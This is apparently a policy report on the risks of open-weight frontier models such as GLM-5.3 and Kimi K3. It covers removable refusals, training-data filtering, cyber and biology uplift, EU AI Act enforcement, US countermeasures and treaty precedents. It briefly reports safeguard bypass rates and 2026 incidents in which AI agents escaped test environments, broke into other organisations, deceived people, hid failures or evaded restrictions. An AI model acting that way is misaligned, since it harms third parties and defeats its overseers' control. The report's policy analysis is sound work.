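People with the weights and enough technical skill can remove a model's trained refusals while keeping most of its abilities. Many would not need to alter the model at all. Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards of an unaltered GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's safeguards. According to Irregular, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. Z.ai had spent two weeks on safety work with vetted security partners, but evidently left a lot undone.

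When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could add a new filter for every user. If testers found a similar weakness in K3, Moonshot could fix its own service and publish a better version, but anyone who had downloaded the old version could keep using it. Moonshot cannot find out how many copies exist.

A model's abilities can also grow after release, as people write better software around it, give it new tools, or let it work longer on each problem. The developer of an open-weight model has to judge in advance what others will manage to do with it over several years, and pre-release testing is the last chance to act on the result. Two weeks is a short time to make that judgment, and the government testers had only one week with K3 before publishing their assessment.

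Size still keeps the largest models off home computers. The weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to IT之家. Just holding the compressed version in memory would take about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. A criminal group could rent that many. A cloud company that checks its customers might notice, but ten chips is far below the 758 H200s at which the American remote-access rule begins.

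Smaller models are easier to run and may still be dangerous. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a reduced version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. Low prices help anyone who wants to make many attempts. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long run of its network attack would cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

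### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

If refusals can be removed, a developer can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove texts relevant to biological weapons. The models knew little about the subject but did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data. They were also more than ten times as resistant to being taught the missing material as models with earlier defences.

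A filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it into the request, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. The filtered models were also several hundred times smaller than K3, and a larger model might infer more of the information missing from its training data. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because much of the danger in biology lies in specialised facts, whereas a model that writes and debugs software well already has many of the skills needed to attack it.

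Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro, a frontier-scale model, but kept the material on general coding, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81.0 percent and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but left most of the ability. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified these results when it announced them.

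K3.1 Pro still did far better than K3 on ExploitBench, even with the cyber data removed. Improvements in general coding and in working through long tasks seem to have raised its hacking ability. Moonshot's restraint also achieved less because an attacker who found K3.1 Pro inadequate could turn to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the internal test in Moonshot's own results. If several developers publish models of about the same strength, filtering is another weakest-link good, because the protection depends on the developer that filters least.

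According to the Indian Express, Moonshot aims not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this would allow the company to publish a model that equalled the best closed one. But a Chinese developer has publicly committed to weakening a product for safety reasons, when no binding Chinese rule in force at the time required it. Z.ai's delay was also voluntary. Developers in a country that stays outside the rules may still take some precautions.

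### What defenders and researchers gain

The same models also help people protect their software. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, of which 1,097 were of medium to high severity and some were about forty years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). This is Z.ai's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations check their own code, including old systems that get little attention.

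Open weights give defenders advantages that a closed service can't easily match. Defenders can keep their code on their own machines, as Hugging Face did in July. They can also rely on a model that the developer can't change without warning or discontinue, and that a foreign government can't cut off overnight. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

However, attackers and defenders get these benefits at the same time. Under a limited release like that of Mythos Preview, trusted defenders have months to search for flaws before criminals get a similar tool, while Z.ai's vetted partners had two weeks. A compromise would be to give defenders a longer head start before publishing the weights. This would preserve most of the advantages for researchers and small companies, but a developer who waits may lose customers to one who doesn't.

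The reaction to GLM-5.3 partly reflected commercial interests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company sells a competing closed model, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* replies that early tests of other open-weight models suggest the alarm may exceed the threat, and cites K3's failure to run its own code in ExploitBench. That is fair evidence about K3 but weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which later produced 50 complete exploits on the same benchmark. The later tests support the substance of Brockman's warning.

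The important question for policy is how much more harm people could do with an open-weight model than without it. People who could not otherwise write an exploit gain more than skilled criminals, who already have tools and may only work faster. None of the benchmarks measures this difference directly, since they test the model alone rather than a person working with it.

### The biology trial

In biology, one experiment has compared people with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. Half could use the AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

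The AI group did no better at completing the core sequence of tasks, which four people (5.2 percent) finished with AI and five (6.6 percent) finished without it. The AI group succeeded somewhat more often in four of the five individual tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent). None of these differences was statistically significant. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

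This trial is the best evidence that a model's knowledge of biology doesn't translate easily into laboratory work. Novices have to handle pipettes and keep cells alive, and written advice is of limited help with that. But so few people completed the whole sequence that the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. It also provides no evidence about people with some training, who might manage the manual work and need help with the harder decisions.

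The models have improved since then, and if the lag is four to seven months, open-weight models caught up with the ones in the trial by early 2026. The trial is therefore reassuring about the open-weight models of that time, but much less so about K3.1 Pro. The cyber tests also don't show how far open-weight models lag in biology. AISI says its estimate covers only cyber, and Kimi K2.5's results suggest that the lag in dual-use knowledge may be shorter. To learn how much danger a downloadable model adds, a government would need to repeat the trial with current models and people of different skill levels.

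### Harm so far

No open-weight model is publicly known to have been involved in a catastrophe on the scale that frontier AI rules are meant to prevent. In the most striking incidents of 2026, developers lost control of their own closed models during tests. One of these incidents involved OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. In September Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. The Straits Times notes that, unlike in the American incidents, there was no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control.

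This record is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about earlier open-weight models, which people have been able to download for years. It is much weaker evidence about the current ones. At the start of December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about three months and K3.1 Pro's for less than one, which left little time for attackers to learn what the models can do or for investigators to work out how an attack happened.

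Investigators may also fail to connect an attack with the model behind it. When someone misuses a closed service, the developer has records of the requests and can give them to the police. Anthropic and OpenAI found several of their own models' intrusions by searching such records. A person who runs K3 on private servers sends no requests to Moonshot, and an exploit K3 writes need not differ from one a human wrote. Smaller crimes committed with open-weight models could therefore be fairly common without appearing in any count.

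## How far can one country's own law reach?

A government can't recall a model that a foreign developer has posted for download, but it can make rules for anyone who sells, hosts or uses AI in its territory. How well those rules work depends mostly on what the developer wants from that country. The European Union relies on the value of its market to developers, while American officials have mostly considered measures against particular Chinese companies.

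### How the AI Act binds a developer abroad

The AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) compares this reach to that of the EU's data protection law. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time. The legal definition of a provider, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, includes those who supply a model "free of charge".

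EU law can cover a developer that never deals with a European customer. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a developer supplies its model to a company outside the EU, and that company sells a product containing the model in the EU, the developer generally still counts as the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding such use, and the provider's duties then pass to the company that sold the product in the EU.

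A foreign developer must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. This gives the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, someone within its jurisdiction. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why, according to the text quoted in *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*.

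According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it has done so. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

Developers of free and open-source models have fewer duties only if their models fall below the systemic-risk level, as the European Commission's *Article 53* and BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* set out.

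| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Either kind, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | No | No | Yes |

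If the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as Epoch AI estimates, the models they produced get no exemption. Kimi K3 might not qualify in any case, because the exemption requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Willison (2026) quotes a clause in K3's licence that requires model-hosting companies with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

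Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. Nearly all the models that matter for frontier safety came to market after the 2025 date.

### Who signed the code of practice

The code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is about systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among those that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are also missing from the list.

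Some signatories were reluctant. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Google warned of unintended consequences, and xAI called parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". They signed anyway, which suggests that they want to stay in the European market. But a missing signature proves little about a company's safety work, since the Act applies whether or not the company signs.

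### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*. The Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

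Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. More than 30 companies received one, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that roughly ten developers of the most advanced models received questions on security and roughly twenty companies received questions on copyright. She confirmed that Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

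OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents had broken into other organisations during tests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office had not discovered the Hugging Face attack through its own supervision. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, Yicai reports.

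By early December, the Commission had not publicly fined a model developer or ordered a model off the market. That is unsurprising after four months, but it means nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to an order it disliked. The Chinese companies' responses will be especially informative because those companies have less to lose in Europe.

The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar number for AI safety staff across the whole office. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on 60 independent experts. The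 European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records that they held a special meeting in October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

### The Brussels effect

European rules sometimes change what companies do outside Europe. A manufacturer that must meet a strict European standard may decide it is cheaper to sell one product worldwide than to make two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. It differs from governments copying European laws, but the two often go together because companies that already comply have less reason to oppose a similar law at home.

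Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be too large for companies to give up, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to treat the strict market separately.

The EU meets the first condition for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell to European businesses and consumers. Its binding testing duties are stricter than American or Chinese ones, and they apply to products sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. Enforcement is the weak point because the evaluation unit is small.

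Companies can treat Europe separately more easily for some duties than for others. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells much the same model everywhere, so if European law makes it test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, the results apply in every country. Protecting the weights only in Europe would do little to prevent theft, since a thief needs only one copy. But a developer could run stricter filters only for users with European addresses, or report an accident only to Brussels. European law should therefore have the most effect outside Europe on testing and security, and less on safeguards that a developer can switch on by location.

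A company could also withhold the product from Europe, as Meta and Apple have done over other laws. The maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, might even encourage this. A developer that makes 10 percent of its sales in the EU at a 20 percent profit margin earns a profit there equal to only 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. But complying with the current duties costs far less than the fine or the lost profit, so the leading American developers have good reason to stay and comply.

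It is hard to tell how far the effect has already gone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tested their models for dangerous capabilities before the code existed, so they might run the same tests without it. A change in a company's worldwide practice soon after an order from the AI Office would be much better evidence of the effect.

The Brussels effect is weaker for developers that publish their weights, because they earn less from each additional country and some of their users never become customers.

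### American measures against Chinese models

Kimi K3 prompted a debate in Washington about Chinese models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, opposes a general ban, partly because nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. A ban without published evidence would also look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. The article proposes public testing first, then standards, then restrictions based on the test results.

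#### Standards and government purchases

The US government could have CAISI test every important Chinese model and publish the results. According to a Just Security article, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CAISI and Britain published their joint assessment of K3 within days, which shows that faster publication is possible. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

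Commerce's standards agency could turn such tests into guidelines. It can't make them binding, but government contracts could. A guideline on protecting sensitive government information became a condition for defence contractors this way, and the government could also choose to buy only from companies whose models had passed the tests. Australia, Taiwan and Texas used their purchasing power more bluntly in early 2025, when they barred DeepSeek from government devices.

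Purchasing rules protect the government from models it might otherwise use. Just Security reports that the security company CrowdStrike found R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A ministry can avoid that risk by not using R1, but this does not protect it from a criminal who uses R1 to attack it.

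The proposed standards would also mix two different concerns, measuring both how easily users can get around a model's safeguards and whether the model is ideologically aligned with a foreign adversary. A model that repeats Beijing's account of the Tiananmen Square massacre is a poor source of history, but that doesn't make it more useful for building a weapon. If a single pass or fail covered both concerns, foreign governments would find it easier to dismiss a failing result as political.

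#### Sanctions

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models without permission. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3 and used advanced chips directly and through clusters in Thailand. The timing casts some doubt on Fable's importance, since Anthropic had offered it to the public for only about eighteen days in total when Moonshot announced K3, although distillation doesn't always need many examples.

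A sanctioned developer could lose foreign customers, investors and suppliers, but Z.ai's case suggests it might still be able to publish capable models. The Commerce Department added the company, then called Zhipu, to its Entity List in January 2025, which restricted American exports to it. Z.ai later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing may have slowed its progress, but GLM-5.3 still came close to Claude Mythos Preview at developing exploits.

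#### Hosts and cloud companies

Restrictions on hosts would affect many more users. The Commerce Department can prohibit transactions involving foreign information technology that threatens national security, and Just Security suggests using this power to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to services in China. There are two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a category of technology for internet-connected cars from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

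A ban modelled on the Kaspersky case would name a developer such as Moonshot, while one modelled on the car rule could cover all Chinese models above some level of capability. The broader ban would need to define when a model stops being Chinese. Cursor, an American company, built Composer 2.5 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a ban on Chinese models might or might not cover Composer 2.5.

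K3's licence would make a ban on dealings with Moonshot more effective. Large hosts need an agreement with the company, so if American law forbade them to sign one, they could not lawfully offer the model. Smaller hosts don't need one. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter on 27 July.

A government could instead let companies host foreign models only if they supply some of the missing safeguards. Like the developer of a closed model, a host can filter requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. At present, customers can't assume that a host has tested the model. According to Just Security, Microsoft states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves risk assessment to the customer.

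Duties on hosts would be useful against people who want convenience, including many low-skilled criminals. A better organised group could get around them by buying about ten chips, or renting them from a foreign company that doesn't vet its customers. A duty to filter would also need exceptions for defenders, since overly broad filters were why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July.

The EU has begun to use intermediaries in another area. When its ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, the Commission immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). App stores are good points of control because most phone users install software only from them, but model weights are available from more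 places.

### Could British law shape what developers do abroad?

Britain has a smaller market than the EU and no frontier AI statute, but some researchers think it could still influence foreign developers. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of an expert meeting at Oxford on a bill the government was then preparing. It describes hopes for a "London Effect", in which foreign companies and governments would follow a well-designed British law because it was clear and nobody else had written a good one.

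The British government was advised not to claim too much power abroad. Under the proposal, Britain would accept safety assurances from foreign regulators it trusted but keep its own power to act in emergencies. As a backstop, the law would apply to any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

That clause would cover a developer that sells nothing in Britain, so on paper it would reach further than a rule about sales. A British court could declare that Moonshot had broken the law, but if Moonshot had no staff, money or customers in Britain, the government would have trouble collecting a fine or stopping a release. The clause would be much more useful against an American company with a London office.

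Caputo and colleagues also suggest offering free evaluations and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models. A country can do this without any power over the developer, as long as the developer wants what is offered. Z.ai let vetted partners examine GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing it, which suggests that an open-weight developer might accept competent help. AISI could find weak safeguards during a similar review, but the developer would decide whether to fix them.

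The London Effect remains untested, since Britain had no frontier bill as of September 2026. By then the EU, California and New York had passed laws that other governments could copy. Britain's influence has come mainly from AISI's expertise, which foreign developers value even though no statute backs it.

### Where domestic law stops

A developer that doesn't need the European market is the hardest to influence. It can refuse to appoint a representative, ignore requests for information and leave a fine unpaid. The AI Office could then try to keep the model out of European products, but the developer would lose only customers it was willing to do without.

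The AI Act does cover free downloads, but withdrawing or recalling a model achieves little once people have copied the weights. The threat of a fine works only if the developer has something to lose in Europe. To act before the weights spread, the AI Office would need to learn about the model and test it before release, but it has no power to make developers wait for approval.

The law is also weak against people who alter a downloaded model. According to BDO, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so whoever does it doesn't take on a provider's duties. The rule is sensible for a small company adapting a model to Hungarian,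 and a rule that caught only dangerous modifications would be hard to write. Criminal law still applies to what people do with the modified model.

A third gap is models that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

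Courts may have to decide which reading is right. Even on the official's reading, the law applies only after something has gone wrong. The Commission's guidelines help somewhat because they count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. So a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has a reason to manage its risks from the beginning. But the guidelines do little about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra if its developer shelves the release and keeps using it in the laboratory. The government where the developer works can regulate development itself, as New York's law does.

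The AI Act does not cover military systems, as the head of the AI Office acknowledged in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

Market rules don't protect a country against someone who attacks from abroad with a model that nobody sold, hosted or ran there. The country's government can investigate, request extradition or retaliate, but only if it can identify the attacker, and it depends on cooperation from a foreign government that may be protecting them. It can protect the country better by making such attacks less likely to succeed.

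### Defences that work whoever built the model

Patching software, screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early all protect people even if no one knows which model an attacker used. A government can pay for much of this work or require companies on its territory to do it.

AI has made patching more urgent. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the Commission's vice-president says a major software vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while AI can create working exploits in minutes or hours for a fraction of what human experts cost.

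How much patching helps depends on how quickly computer owners install the patches. Suppose defenders use a closed model to find a flaw, and publish a patch five months before attackers get a downloadable model that can exploit it. If owners patch half of the remaining unpatched machines each month, only 3 percent are still vulnerable when the downloadable model arrives. If patching half takes six months, 56 percent are still vulnerable. The first rate is plausible for phones and browsers that update themselves, but hospital equipment and factory controllers are more likely to resemble the second, and some old devices never get a patch. Spending on faster patching for such equipment would therefore make better use of the months that safeguards on closed models provide.

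DNA screening applies when a biological attacker has to obtain physical material. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. A government can require this of every company on its territory and forbid laboratories to buy from companies that don't do it. An attacker could still order from a careless company abroad, split a sequence into short pieces, or buy a benchtop DNA synthesizer. Someone with a natural sample of a pathogen wouldn't need to order DNA at all. AI can also help people disguise an order. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that protein-design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught most of the rewritten versions, but not all.

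If an attack gets through, early detection limits the damage. When infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means finding it when, say, 1,000 people are infected instead of 32,000. Hospitals that report unusual illnesses and laboratories that test sewage for viruses can provide this early warning, which is just as useful against natural epidemics. It can't protect the first victims, and it helps less if a disease spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill, or if no vaccine or treatment is available once doctors have identified it.

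These defences can absorb occasional attacks of a familiar kind. They would have more trouble with many attacks at once, because repair teams and hospitals have limited capacity. A cheap model lets one group try hundreds of targets in parallel. An engineered pathogen that spreads quickly and resists existing treatments could overwhelm even a country with good surveillance. If a developer lost control of an AI system, patches would make it harder for the system to break into other computers, but patches and disease surveillance would do little else.

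## Can an international agreement hold when some states stay out?

Patching software and screening DNA orders can limit the harm from a dangerous model, but they don't stop anyone abroad from building one. To do that, governments need an agreement that also affects countries outside it. They have tried such agreements for refrigerants, shipping, money laundering, taxes, nuclear weapons and spyware, and the results have varied widely.

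### How older agreements treated outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was the most successful agreement of this kind. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. They also agreed to stop trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing products containing them from those countries. A country that stayed out to keep selling CFCs would have had few customers. Poorer members got ten extra years and money for new equipment, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes, so joining was fairly cheap. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and use of these chemicals has now fallen by about 98 percent.

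Members considered extending the trade ban to goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can hardly tell whether a manufacturer used them to clean a circuit board. Members could also cheat. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

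Shipping safety depends less on which states join an agreement. An owner can register a ship in almost any country, and more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage sails under the flags of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Because some countries barely inspected the ships on their registers, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their own ports and share the results. An inspector can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it. The main safety conventions also forbid ports to treat a ship more leniently because its flag state never joined. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, audits its member states. The agency can't punish them, but ports can use its findings to decide which ships to delay or turn away. Port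 inspections miss trade that never passes through a strict port, such as the Russian and Iranian oil that hundreds of old tankers carry to buyers who make few checks.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes rules against money laundering and publishes two lists of countries that apply them badly. It can't fine anyone, but banks look harder at payments to and from a listed country, which makes doing business there slower and more expensive. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that countries on the milder "grey" list lost capital inflows worth 7.6 percent of GDP on average. The United Arab Emirates spent two years on that list and got off in 2024 by tightening its controls. By the FATF's own count, 76 percent of countries had satisfactory rules in 2022, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, but enforcement had improved much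 less. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the harsher list for years.

The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021, lets other countries collect what a low-tax country forgoes. If a large company based in country A makes $100 million in country B and pays 5 percent tax there, A can collect another $10 million to bring the tax up to the 15 percent minimum. If A doesn't take part, other countries where the company operates can collect it instead. B's low rate no longer saves the company anything, so B has a reason to raise the rate and keep the money, as Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates did in 2025. But after the US Congress considered a retaliatory tax, the G7 agreed in June 2025 to exempt companies with American parents from the main rules, and the wider group accepted this in January 2026.

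The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea left, then tested its first bomb in 2006. Even so, nine countries have the bomb today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have it by the 1970s. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the difficulty of making bomb-grade uranium or plutonium. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Supplier countries then tightened their export rules, but in 2008 they made an exception for India, which they by then wanted to trade with.

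Spyware controls worked worst. In 2013 dozens of countries added spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and on technology with military uses. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that sellers systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to get around controls. For example, after the Israeli company QuaDream came under export controls, it used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers. Cross-border investment also makes it hard to find out who owns a seller.

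### What made the difference

| Agreement | What outsiders stand to lose | How others notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in the chemicals and in products containing them | Customs checks, air samples | Every country joined |
| Ship inspections | Use of members' ports | Inspectors board the ship | Some trade avoids strict ports |
| FATF lists | Easy access to foreign banks | Reviews of laws and results | Better laws, patchy enforcement |
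| Minimum tax | Tax revenue, which goes to another country | Company accounts | Low-tax countries raised rates, the US got an exemption |
| Nuclear treaty | Nuclear fuel and equipment | Inspections, satellites, test explosions | Four countries armed outside it |
| Spyware controls | Very little | Hardly at all | Sellers moved |

The agreements worked best when outsiders needed something from the members and members could see what outsiders were doing. Refrigerator makers needed customers abroad, and shipowners needed ports. A state that wants nuclear weapons needs a rare material and large plants to make it. Spyware sellers need only a few good programmers, ordinary computers and a customer, often a government that wants secrecy. These six cases differ in too many other ways to prove the pattern, but a 2022 study that Trager and colleagues cite offers some support. It concluded that most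 international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those tied to trade and finance did best.

Frontier AI resembles both the successes and the failures. A developer that sells a closed model wants large markets and needs chips that very few companies can make. Others can also often see a large training site. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think data centres with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. But once a developer posts a model for download, it spreads as easily as spyware, and someone using it on ten rented chips is very hard to notice.

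### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Each country would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's laws met a common minimum and were enforced. One minimum they suggest would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre would lose its licence if it rented chips to an unlicensed developer. Countries that sign the rules but lack the experts to enforce them could ask the organisation to inspect companies on their behalf.

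Certified countries would ban imports of any product whose supply chain uses AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export chips and models to uncertified countries. Aviation already works roughly this way, since the United States can bar airlines from a country whose regulators fall short of international standards.

Members of an agreement usually hope that someone else will bear the cost of punishing an outsider. To overcome this free-riding, the agreement could certify only countries that write the import and export bans into their own law. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate. Members would need to act together only if they wanted to avoid enforcing the rules.

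Fewer countries would sign at the start, however, and the system could collapse if one large market left. The other members would probably accept the loss if a country that bought 2 percent of their AI exports lost its certificate, but they might prefer to change the rule if it bought 40 percent. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few key markets could set off such a collapse by leaving.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce on products that were made with an uncertified model but don't contain it. A government could keep an uncertified chatbot out of its app stores, but it could hardly tell whether a foreign car maker had used an uncertified model to write its brake software. Digital watermarks and supply-chain audits would catch honest mistakes more easily than deliberate concealment. A ban therefore seems workable for the models and for products that openly rely on them,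 but not for everything made with their help. Even a perfectly enforced ban would put little pressure on developers who release their models for free, because they have no sales to lose.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips to press countries to comply. An international agency would set minimum rules for frontier training and check that countries follow them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that passed the check. A country that failed could qualify later by changing its rules.

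The aim is to prevent "compute havens", jurisdictions whose lax rules would attract developers as tax havens attract money. Without new chips, a haven's developers would soon fall behind. Belfield argues that the agreement would need active participation from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the companies behind the most advanced chips are based. Many steps in chip production have only one manufacturer worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each nuclear item under export control.

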